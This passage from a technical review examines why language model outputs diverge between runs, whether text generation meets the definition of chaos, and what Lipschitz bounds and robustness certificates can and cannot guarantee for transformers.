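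Sampled texts should therefore diverge sooner than greedy ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found this in repeated runs of coding agents, which are models that work on software by issuing commands and reading the results. For DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at temperature 0.6 and 32 at temperature 0.

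### The chance of at least one different token

If each token has a chance q of differing between two runs that have agreed so far, and the chances are independent, then the probability that the texts differ somewhere in n tokens is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance per token (q) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
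| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so even a very small q makes identical texts unlikely.

But the independence assumption is wrong in practice. Khan and Kumar R measured 37 changed tokens in 5,253 positions on school arithmetic problems, so q is about 0.7%. The formula then predicts that 60% of 128-token answers will differ. In their separate test on such problems, only 41% did, probably because near-ties cluster, so that some answers contain several and others none. Near-ties were about twice as common on multiple-choice science questions where the model had to explain its choice as on arithmetic problems, and 78% of the science answers differed.

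The same multiplication appears in a well-known argument that language models must fail at long outputs. If each token has a 1% chance of being an error, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that most tokens matter little, and gives a small number k of key tokens their own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

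Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, 10 key tokens each have a 1% error rate and the rest each have a 0.001% error rate. The whole text is then correct about 90% of the time. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would be correct 0.004% of the time. This formula still assumes that errors are independent, and it leaves out the possibility that a model corrects its own errors.

### Different words, same answer

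For anyone who needs identical text, Cooper and colleagues are right to treat the first differing token as the only event that matters, because everything after it belongs to two different texts. But most users care about the answer, which can be the same even after the texts diverge.

Sometimes even the wording converges again. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), two thirds of the texts that had diverged from a greedily decoded reference later shared a run of eight tokens with it.

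A model's answer changes less often than its wording. Khan and Kumar R compared 192 pairs of differing explanations in which both texts named an option, and the option differed in only 2 pairs. The model was right on only a third of the questions they could check, so it often gave the same wrong answer both times.

How much a split matters depends on the task. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in the two number formats, only 26.2% of the programs it wrote were identical, but 97.6% got the same result when tested. Programs can differ in variable names or comments and still do the same thing. On school arithmetic, the same model switched between a right and a wrong answer on 19% of problems. Each step of a calculation uses earlier results, so one different number can change every later step.

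Safety verdicts can also remain stable, as they did for DeepSeek-V3 in the rerun test by Zhou and colleagues. But a split could still matter a great deal if one of the two near-tied tokens began a refusal and the other began a compliant answer.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a forking token if exchanging it leads to a very different outcome. Researchers find these tokens by generating many continuations from each alternative and comparing the outcomes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows with an example that a small margin between the likeliest next tokens isn't enough to identify a forking token. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 67,000 characters of reasoning about a geometry problem, and the researchers generated 16 continuations from each line break to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. That chance swung between 62% and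 100% in the first quarter of the text, where the model set up a calculation, made a mistake and corrected it. Yet six of the ten points the researchers picked for high uncertainty about the next token came later, when every continuation already reached the right answer and the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

### Whether reasoning recovers

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested changes much larger than a single token. They took correct reasoning from nine open models, cut it off at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and altered what came before the cut. For example, they inserted a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or random characters, or they paraphrased all the reasoning so far. Each model then continued its own altered reasoning eight times, and a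 problem counted as solved if at least five of the eight answers were right.

Most models solved nearly all the problems despite the changes, though they recovered less well from early changes than from late ones. The weakest of the nine, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was also the model Jaca and colleagues used, so their trajectory experiments may understate how well larger models recover. In a test with changes at the 30% mark, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 94.0% and QwQ-32B 99.3%. When QwQ-32B continued from the small model's altered reasoning, it solved 97.1%, so recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning.

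Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" seem to help. They became more common right after most changes and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning, instead cut the share of sentences that expressed doubt from 15% to under 8%. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including false facts. Adding the word "Wait" sometimes repaired the damage. It raised the share of logic problems solved by 20.5 percentage points when the start of an unrelated piece of reasoning had been inserted at the 10% mark.

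Recovery can take much more reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning more than three times as long on average. Rounding alone can also change the length considerably. When Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems in BF16, the length of its answer to a given problem varied across hardware set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

These recovery rates would probably be lower on harder problems. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which excludes many borderline problems, where a small change is most likely to flip the answer.

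### Whether agents' errors compound

An agent's tokens become commands, and the results of those commands are added to its context, so one different word can change what the agent finds out. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a bug in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search", searched a single file, and later put its fix in the wrong place. The other continued "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

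Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that early differences cascade into different outcomes. The example is consistent with that, but it can't show that the changed word caused the failure. Nearly all pairs of runs split within the first 1% of their length, even pairs that end in the same result, and either run could have gone wrong later for another reason. Testing whether the word was the cause would require sampling many continuations from each side of the split, as in the search for forking tokens.

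Their 60,000 runs do show how often outcomes vary. On 500 real software problems, one set-up with DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but 15.5% all five times, so more than a third of the problems had mixed results. The overall score had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. If each problem had an independent 34.4% chance of being solved, it would be 2.1 points. However much differences grow within a run, they seem to average out across problems.

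Individual tasks can also switch between pass and fail at temperature 0. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks did so across two runs with the same model.

Evidence on whether agents correct their early errors is mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that errors in a model's earlier output make further errors more likely. A 2026 survey, *The Horizon Gap*, reports that without outside feedback, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it, and sometimes make it worse.

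This appears to conflict with the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues measured, perhaps because most of their changes inserted text from elsewhere. Earlier work cited in *ReflectPO* (2026) found that agents are worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. A model may spot a stray paragraph about the American Civil War in a maths problem more easily than its own plausible mistake. *World Model Science* (September 2026) says it is still unclear why some agents recover from an early error and others suddenly fail.

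A tester who records only whether an agent passes or fails can also miss differences in what the agent does from run to run. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents five times on identical cases. In 38 cases the agents' medical orders differed between runs while the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same, and in 36 of those the agent failed all five times. With one model, some of the differences were in the medication or the dose.

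## Whether the behaviour meets the definition of chaos

Ordinary text generation resembles chaos in several ways, but no experiment so far has shown that it meets the definition, and some evidence counts against it. It meets one condition, bounded motion, which is undisputed because normalization and a fixed vocabulary keep the model's numbers within limits. The other three conditions (no randomness, no repeating cycle and long-run exponential separation) are harder to judge, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a time step.

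### Layers or tokens as time

Li and colleagues make the boldest claim, concluding that "large language models are chaotic systems". They treat each layer as a time step in their measurements. They acknowledge that the layers differ from one another and are few in number, so the long-run average that the definition requires can't be calculated from them.

Generated tokens are a better choice, because the same network produces every one of them. Li and colleagues define a second exponent for this case:

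λ = (1/m) · ln(|δₘ| / |δ₀|), as δ₀ shrinks to zero

Here δ₀ is a perturbation to the prompt's embeddings, and δₘ is the difference between the two embedded texts after m tokens. They report no measurement of λ, but for greedy decoding its value follows from the definition. Every finite answer has a smallest logit margin between a chosen token and the runner-up. Unless that margin is exactly zero, a small enough perturbation changes no token, so the two texts still differ only by the original perturbation. Then δₘ/δ₀ is 1 and λ is 0, however much larger perturbations change the answer.

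Unlike a chaotic system, greedy generation has a threshold, perhaps a very small one, below which an error in the starting point leaves the entire answer unchanged.

### Exponential growth

Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential curves fitted badly and that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent. The exponent could be negative while the two texts agreed, and turned positive only when a token differed.

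They also converted the sentences of each text into vectors with a separate model, and the distance between runs, measured with these vectors, grew more gradually. But smoothing can make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose the distance between two runs jumps from 0 to 1 at a single token and stays there, and a researcher averages it over 16 tokens, the window Jaca and colleagues used for their exponents. The average is 1/16 at the jump and rises by 1/16 with each token, reaching 1 after 15 more. Its average exponential growth rate over those 15 tokens is ln(16)/15, or about 0.18 per token, although neither the distance nor its average grew exponentially.

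One defence of the chaos claim is that a chaotic system also appears to jump when its state is recorded coarsely. For example, suppose two paths of the logistic map start at 0.2 and 0.200001, and we record only whether each value is above or below 0.5. The two records are identical up to step 17 and differ at step 18. The split looks sudden, but the gap between the underlying values had been growing on average from the start. On this view, tokens are a coarse record of the model's internal values, which separate exponentially.

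A language model doesn't carry its hidden numbers forward as the logistic map does, where every step is a new stage at which a difference can grow. As long as the two texts agree, the runs differ only because of the perturbed prompt. In the model Jaca and colleagues used, that perturbation passes through at most 28 layers to reach a later token, whether the token is the tenth or the thousandth. A longer text gives the perturbation more routes through attention, but no more stages at which to grow. So the gap can't keep compounding while the tokens agree, and once a token differs, the gap is soon about as large as it can get. This fits the negative exponents that Jaca and colleagues found before the texts split.

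### Loops that can be chaotic

An exponent makes more sense in a model that applies the same layer over and over. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, trained such a model to solve Sudoku puzzles. Its rule is:

X(t+1) = Norm( X(t) + η · (C + A(X(t))) )

X(t) is the set of numbers that represents the puzzle after t steps, C is the encoded puzzle, A is attention, η is a step size, and Norm is normalization. The model was trained to run for 16 steps, but it can run for any number, and its accuracy rises with extra steps.

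The largest Lyapunov exponent, estimated from the Jacobians of 16 steps on one randomly chosen puzzle, was slightly positive in accurate models, at about 0.1. A language version with 96 million parameters had an exponent of 0.196.

An exponent of 0.1 multiplies the gap between two nearby states by only about five over 16 steps, which is too little to establish chaos. Tomihari and Karakida therefore also ran two nearby states for 10,000 steps and found that the gap grew exponentially. This is the right kind of test, because the rule stays the same and the run is long. But it doesn't confirm the rate, because they recorded only 300 points, or about one every 33 steps. At a rate of 0.1, the gap would grow 28-fold between points, so only a couple of them would fall on the rising part of the curve.

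Attention can therefore produce something like chaos when a model applies it repeatedly. But this model lacks the feed-forward blocks of an ordinary language model, and it passes all its numbers to the next step instead of a single token.

The loop that Jones studied is closer to ordinary generation, since it runs a complete released model. It feeds back a weighted blend of the possible next tokens, always after the same fixed prompt, so the rule never changes and the run needn't end. Jones measured the exponent by following a twin run that started 10⁻⁶ away, resetting the gap to that size after every step, and also by calculating the growth from the network's derivatives. The two results agreed to within 0.0041 at 448 combinations of settings. In one region of settings for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 30% of combinations were chaotic, and 74% of a random sample of these stayed chaotic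 for 100,000 steps. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also showed chaos.

Jones's formula for how the loop stretches a small gap explains why this result doesn't carry over to greedy decoding:

stretch per step = (1/T) · Σ · J

J is the network's Jacobian, T is the temperature, and Σ measures how widely the embeddings of the likely next tokens vary. For two candidate tokens with probabilities p and 1−p, Σ is proportional to p(1−p). With a logit margin of 1, p is 0.73 at T = 1, and p(1−p)/T is about 0.20. At T = 0.1, p is 0.99995, and p(1−p)/T is about 0.00045. Lowering the temperature tenfold cuts this part of the stretch by a factor of more than 400.

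As the loop approaches greedy decoding, it erases small differences except near a tie between the most likely tokens. When Jones varied only the temperature in four long sweeps, chaos appeared between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9. In the greedy limit, the loop can only move among the 151,936 token embeddings, so it must eventually repeat.

### Randomness

Greedy decoding with fixed arithmetic meets the condition that the rule contains no randomness, but sampling doesn't. Farid describes sampled generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the present state determines only the probabilities of the next state.

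A fixed seed makes sampling reproducible, but much of the text's irregularity then comes from the random number generator, which would make even a simple model look erratic. A fairer test would be to run the model on two slightly different prompts with the same random draws and measure whether the gap between the runs grows.

When Jaca and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of decoding greedily, the pattern they had taken as a sign of chaos in the last layer broke down. They conclude that randomness suppresses the chaos. Even if they are right, their claim of chaos doesn't cover the sampled answers that many people receive from chatbots.

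### Repetition

If a model's next token depends only on a fixed-length window of recent tokens, greedy decoding must eventually repeat itself, because the number of possible windows is finite. Once a window recurs, everything after it recurs too. A chaotic path never repeats, so strictly speaking such a model can't be chaotic.

This argument is valid but proves little about real answers, because the guaranteed repetition could come long after they end. Jaca and colleagues used a window of 3,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 151,936, which allows 151,936³⁰⁹⁶ different windows, or about 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰.

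Defenders of the chaos claim can add that simulated weather is finite too. A computer stores the state of a simulated atmosphere with a limited number of digits, so the simulation must also repeat eventually, but nobody concludes from this that weather isn't chaotic. This is a fair answer to the counting argument.

But the comparison works only if the finite system approximates a continuous one. In a 64-bit simulation, a gap can grow from about 10⁻¹⁶ of a variable's size up to its full size, and with more digits it could start smaller and grow for longer at the same rate. Two different texts, however, must differ by at least one token. More precise arithmetic doesn't change that minimum, though it makes rounding less likely to decide a near-tie. The loop that Jones studied is more like simulated weather because its state varies almost continuously, even though it also runs on finite-precision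 numbers, and most of the chaotic cases that Jones rechecked held up with two different starting gaps.

If a model has no fixed window, its context grows with every token, so, as Farid points out, it never returns to an earlier state. It therefore meets the condition of never repeating, even if it writes the same sentence forever. For the condition to be meaningful, researchers have to look only at recent tokens, and small models often do repeat those. Farid found that GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models, write coherent text only in a narrow band of temperatures, falling into loops below it and becoming incoherent above it. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept reworking the same step of arithmetic problems at temperatures below 0.6 until it ran out of its allotted tokens.

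Cycles also appear when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had open and commercial models paraphrase a human-written text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Although a passage has a vast number of possible paraphrases, the outputs settled into a small recurring set. Changing the generation settings, or alternating between prompts or models, disturbed these cycles only slightly.

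A stable cycle is close to the opposite of chaos, since small differences around it die out. But cycles in one task don't rule out chaos in another, just as the logistic map has stable cycles at some settings and chaos at others. Paraphrasing may also be unusually stable because each round has to keep the meaning, although the researchers report the same tendency in other tasks.

### Recurrence plots and fractal dimensions

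Jaca and colleagues offer two more kinds of evidence, both based on the shape of a single path rather than the gap between two paths.

A recurrence plot is a square grid with a row and a column for every token. A dot marks each pair of tokens whose hidden states are close together. If the model passes through a similar series of states twice, the dots form a diagonal line. A periodic system gives long diagonals, random noise gives scattered dots, and a chaotic system gives many short diagonals, because its path follows an earlier stretch for a while and then leaves it. The first layer's plots looked like noise, while the last layer's had many short diagonals, like the plot of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection in the air.

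Ordinary features of writing could produce the same pattern. If an answer uses the phrase "in terms of energy requirements" at token 40 and again at token 300, the similar hidden states will form a diagonal about five dots long, which ends where the wording changes. Jaca and colleagues trace the grid-like patterns in some plots to lists and repeated templates, and note that blocks along the main diagonal often coincide with topics. They also set the threshold for closeness so that 3% or 5% of all pairs would count as close, which means every plot has that share of dots whether or not the path returns to earlier states.

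Jaca and colleagues don't report a simple control, which would be to run a newspaper article through the model and plot the hidden states. A person chose the article's words, so none of the model's output would be fed back as input. If the short diagonals still appeared, they would come from the structure of text.

Their other evidence is the correlation dimension, which describes how a set of points fills space. To estimate it, researchers count the pairs of points closer together than some distance ε. Doubling ε doubles the count for points along a line and quadruples it for points spread over a flat surface. In general, the count grows as ε to the power D, where D is the dimension. Chaotic paths often trace out fractals, for which D isn't a whole number.

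Jaca and colleagues found that hidden states in the last layer had a dimension far below 1,536, the number of values in each state. The estimate depended on how they measured distance, so they treat it as a sign of structure rather than a precise value. But structure doesn't imply chaos. They found that the model's table of about 150,000 token embeddings also had a much lower dimension than random vectors, even though the table is fixed and so can't be chaotic.

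The paths are also too short to estimate a high dimension reliably. A path of 3,096 tokens has about 4.8 million pairs of points. Tracking how the number of pairs within a given distance grows over even a tenfold range of distances requires about 10ᴰ pairs at the larger distance for every one at the smaller, where D is the dimension. A path of this length has too few pairs for that once D is above about 7.

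Jaca and colleagues argue that the loss of this structure under sampling supports their view. The loss could also occur because greedy decoding makes a small model repeat itself, which confines the path to a small region, and sampling breaks up the repetition. Comparing the dimension of repetitive and non-repetitive greedy answers would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the other descriptions predict

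Several explanations other than chaos could account for why a small change to the prompt produces a different text. The perturbation might stay the same size until two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, then change which one is chosen. The layers might amplify it strongly, but only by a finite factor. The model might operate at the "edge of chaos", where the exponent is close to zero and gaps neither grow nor shrink quickly. Or the difference might come from randomness in sampling or from changes in rounding between runs.

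Some of these can be true together, since a token may change because the layers amplified the perturbation and the margin was small. But the descriptions do predict different things about two runs from slightly different starting points:

| Description | Gap between the runs while their tokens agree | Wait before the texts split if the perturbation is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Grows exponentially with each token | Longer by a fixed number of tokens |
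| Near-ties | Stays about the same size | About ten times longer |
| Strong finite amplification | Grows across the layers but not from token to token | About ten times longer |
| Edge of chaos | Grows slowly or not at all | Longer, by a factor of up to about ten |
| Plain randomness | Doesn't affect when the texts split | Unchanged |

On the first prediction, the distances that Jaca and colleagues measured favour near-ties as the explanation, with or without strong amplification in the layers. Khan and Kumar R found that rounding changes only tokens with small logit margins, which also fits this explanation.

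Nobody seems to have tested the second prediction over a wide enough range, although the two explanations predict very different results. Suppose two texts split after about 100 tokens, and a researcher then makes the perturbation a thousand times smaller. If the gap grows exponentially at 0.1 per token, the split should come about 69 tokens later. If the texts split only at near-ties, it should come after roughly 100,000 tokens, which is longer than most answers. Jaca and colleagues couldn't have run this test with their 16-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors would have been larger than such small perturbations, but FP32 would allow perturbations thousands of times smaller than theirs.

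High precision also helps distinguish chaotic loops from periodic ones. Jones ran each loop twice, changing only how the software grouped requests into batches. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two runs drifted apart in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at about the step their exponents predicted, and stayed together in 182 of 192 periodic loops. In BF16, the runs separated within one or two steps in nearly all loops of both kinds, so divergence between two BF16 runs is not evidence of chaos on its own.

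Jones also describes a check that distinguishes chaos from rounding error. As the starting gap shrinks, the measured exponent stays the same if the system is chaotic but keeps rising if rounding error dominates. In Jones's early tests of 70-billion-parameter models, single-precision rounding gave false positive exponents.

The middle regime that Islam and colleagues call chaotic behaves like rounding error on this check, since their measure of sensitivity becomes enormous as the perturbation shrinks. Another of their results also suggests rounding error. They measured how far they could move an embedding in each of 4,096 directions before any bit of the final hidden state changed. The distance was around 10⁻¹⁰ in nearly every direction and typically varied only about threefold. It would have varied far more if the network's real stretching determined when the output changed, because that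 stretching differs enormously between directions. Islam and colleagues also attribute the pattern to rounding, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call it chaos.

Another experiment could show whether differences build up over a text or arise afresh at each step. Jones tried a version of it on Soft Thinking, a reasoning method that feeds blends of tokens back into the model. Changing the batch layout changed 47% of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers to simple additions, and 41% of a 7-billion-parameter model's. Jones then replaced the model's stored numbers with those of a reference run before every blended step, so that no rounding difference could carry over to the next. The percentages fell to 0.8% and zero, respectively. Rounding differences in Soft Thinking therefore change answers by carrying over between steps, though this doesn't show that they grow exponentially.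 Researchers could apply the same reset to ordinary greedy decoding.

The edge-of-chaos description is the hardest to test, because a slightly positive exponent is hard to distinguish from a slightly negative one. Over 16 steps, an exponent of 0.01 multiplies a gap by 1.17, and −0.01 multiplies it by 0.85. Tomihari and Karakida support the idea by showing that only models with exponents near zero were accurate. However, longer training was unstable for the models without normalization and for those whose constraints made the exponent negative, so they trained these for only one pass through the data, compared with 100 for the accurate models. The extra training could explain at least part of the difference in accuracy.

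Chaos in a closely related loop may reveal little about a model's ordinary answers. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplication problems. The model's ordinary sampled answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose blended-token loop was chaotic than on the rest. After Jones adjusted for the difficulty of the problems, they were 0.15 points more accurate, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

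## What Lipschitz bounds say about language models

Whether or not a model is chaotic, a proven limit on how much it can react to a small change would let testers guarantee that certain changes to a prompt leave the output the same. The Lipschitz constant is one such limit. But standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded, and the limits researchers can prove for whole transformers (the type of network behind most language models) are usually far too high to guarantee anything useful.

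### From a constant to a guarantee

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. As Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, point out, some simple functions have no such constant. One is exp(x), which gets steeper without limit as x grows.

The definition above gives the global constant. A local constant applies only to a limited region or to the immediate surroundings of one input. Around a single input, it equals the most the function can stretch a small change in that input, in any direction (the spectral norm of the Jacobian). For example, the local constant of exp(x) is 1 at x = 0 and about 22,000 at x = 10.

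In a review of the field, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how a known constant leads to a robustness certificate. For a model that turns embeddings into logits, the top token can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

radius = (logit margin) / (√2 · L)

A model's top token cannot change within a radius of m/(√2 L) around the input, where m is the margin between the top two logits and L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to logits. The √2 allows for the top logit falling while the runner-up rises. With m = 3 and L = 10, the radius is 0.21.

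A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because the radius also depends on the margin. Dividing all the logits by 10 would cut L from 10 to 1, but it would also cut the margin from 3 to 0.3, so the radius would stay the same. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows only that an output is stable. If a model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. If a model confidently complies with a dangerous request, the certificate would likewise guarantee that it keeps complying.

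### Why standard attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number.

To update token i, attention gives every token j a score of a·xᵢ·xⱼ, where a is a number fixed by training. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens.

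Now suppose xᵢ is 0. Every score is then 0, so all N tokens get the same weight and the output is their ordinary average. If xᵢ rises slightly (and a is positive), the tokens with large positive values gain weight and those with large negative values lose it. The output therefore rises at the rate

rate = a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

The variance can be as large as we like, so the rate has no upper limit. With a = 1 and three tokens, it grows like this:

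| Tokens | Variance | Rate of change of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, −1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0, 10, −10 | 66.7 | 67 |
| 0, 100, −100 | 6,667 | 6,667 |

Making the other tokens ten times larger makes the rate about a hundred times larger, because their size multiplies both the change in the scores and the effect of the new weights on the average. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives softmax's own Lipschitz constant as only 1/2, so softmax does not cause this growth.

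### Bounded inputs give a finite constant

The proof needs token vectors of unlimited size, which real models don't have. The number of possible inputs is finite, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes, so the size of their token vectors must have a maximum. Normalization also rescales every token vector before attention, which keeps its norm below a radius R that depends only on the model's parameters.

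For inputs within that radius, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved an upper bound on the constant. For masked attention, the kind in which each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, it is:

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² · R⁴ · (n + 1) + n )

Here n is the number of tokens, and ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ are the largest factors by which the matrices that compute the scores and the values can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the square root of the prompt's length. If ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R are all 1, it is about 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000.

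The radius R matters even more. Castin and colleagues put the typical length of a token vector at about 15.5 in one version of BERT, an older language model from Google. With R = 15.5 and the matrices still at 1, the bound for 100 tokens is about 4,200 for a single attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer).

In the worst case, the local constant grows with the square root of the text's length. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs that reach this rate by combining one token with many identical copies of another. But if all the tokens are the same and V leaves vectors unchanged, the local constant is 1 at any length. On extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, up to 100 tokens long, the constant in BERT grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a text 16 times as long had about twice the constant. Jaca and colleagues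 measured growth closer to the square root in a newer model.

In trained GPT-2, growth was sometimes faster than the square root. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R. Longer inputs to GPT-2 also seem to have had larger tokens after normalization.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter local bound that depends on how attention spreads its weights over the tokens. It also proposes a training penalty that lowers this bound.

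However, normalization divides by a token's size, so it can greatly enlarge perturbations when that size is close to zero. Most software adds a small constant before dividing to keep the enlargement finite. With a typical constant of 0.00001 added under the square root, normalization can still enlarge a perturbation by a factor of up to about 316.

### Multiplying over layers

The easiest way to bound a whole network is to multiply the bounds of its layers. If one layer stretches a perturbation by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 5, the two together stretch it by at most 15.

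An ordinary layer adds its update to its input, so if the update has a constant of 1, the bound for the layer is 1 + 1, or 2. Over 32 layers the bound is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. This is what different bounds per layer would mean for a token with a logit margin of 3:

| Bound per layer | Bound over 32 layers | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 billion | 0.0000000005 |
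| 10 | 10³² | 2 × 10⁻³² |

The radius in the middle row is about 700,000 times smaller than the perturbations of 0.00035 that Jaca and colleagues added to embeddings without changing the first token.

The product is usually much higher than the true constant, because it is the amount a perturbation would grow if every layer stretched it as much as possible. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

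Researchers can also bound the true Lipschitz constant from below. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the largest stretch found at any sampled input is a lower bound. Islam and colleagues measured a stretch of 615 for one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, so that model's true constant is at least 615, but it could be far below the product over layers.

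A Lipschitz bound can certify far fewer images than a classifier gets right under attack. In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) trained a small transformer to recognise handwritten digits. Its layer-by-layer bound was 1.4 × 10¹³, too high to certify a single image at the chosen perturbation size. When they attacked the model with perturbations of that size, it still classified 63.4% of the images correctly, so the share on which it is both correct and robust is somewhere between 0% and 63.4%.

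Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, points out that a weak certificate can result from either a fragile model or a loose bound, and we can't tell which without knowing how loose the bound is. Calculating the exact worst case is impractical in general. Even for one attention head with two tokens, the problem is NP-hard if the attending token can vary too, so no known method solves every case quickly.

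Ataei instead developed a bound whose error has a known limit, proportional to the square of the perturbation's size. On every attention head in GPT-2 small, it was tighter than CROWN, a standard method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN bounds one operation at a time and adds up worst cases that can't all occur together. But each of Ataei's bounds covers a single head, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads along with other components. Combining the bounds across layers would bring back much of the looseness.

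### What the constant says about chaos

The Lipschitz constant is the largest stretch anywhere, while the Lyapunov exponent λ is the average of the logarithm of the stretch along a path. An average can't exceed the maximum, so for a rule applied over and over,

λ ≤ ln L

If L is below 1, ln L is negative and the system can't be chaotic. Such a rule is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Kim and colleagues use for a related purpose, every path converges exponentially fast to the same point.

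A constant above 1 allows chaos but doesn't establish it. The map x → rx(1−x) on the interval from 0 to 1 shows this well, because its Lipschitz constant is simply r:

| r | Lipschitz constant | Upper limit on λ | Actual λ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 | Settles at 0 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.16 | −0.92 | Settles into a two-step cycle |
| 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 | Chaos |

At r = 3.2, almost every path ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. The slopes at those points are −0.083 and −1.917, so every two steps multiply a small gap between paths by their product, 0.16. The slope reaches 3.2 in size only at the ends of the interval, which are not part of the cycle.

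The Lipschitz constant over many steps doesn't show whether a map is chaotic either. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy*, a 2020 paper, relates the constant to topological entropy, a measure of how quickly distinguishable paths multiply. If the entropy is h, the constant for k steps of a map like this one is at least 2 to the power kh. Chaos with positive entropy therefore makes the constant grow exponentially, but the constant can also grow exponentially without chaos. At r = 3.2, the point 0 maps to itself and the slope there is 3.2, so ten steps stretch a tiny gap beside it by a factor of 3.2¹⁰, or about 113,000, even though nearly all paths end in the stable cycle.

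So even proof that a language model's true Lipschitz constant was in the billions wouldn't be evidence of chaos. A constant below 1 would rule out chaos in a loop such as the one Jones studied, but the loop would also lose all trace of its starting point, because it would end in the same state wherever it started.

Lipschitz bounds can cover a model's logits, but they don't apply directly to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the top token, so its output jumps where two tokens tie for the top, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

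### The gap between embeddings and text

A certificate for embeddings covers every point within some distance of the prompt, but hardly any of those points correspond to text. Replacing a word swaps one token's embedding for another's. If the nearest other token were 0.5 away, a certificate with a radius of 0.2 wouldn't cover any replacement.

Many edits also change the number of tokens. An extra space can add a token and shift all the later ones, and ‖x − y‖ isn't defined for prompts of different lengths.

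One solution is to measure distance in edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the counterpart of the Lipschitz constant as the largest change in the model's output probabilities that a single edit can cause. Brau and colleagues describe a method that bounds each layer's constant under an extended version of this distance, so that one pass through the network certifies a number of edits that cannot change its prediction.

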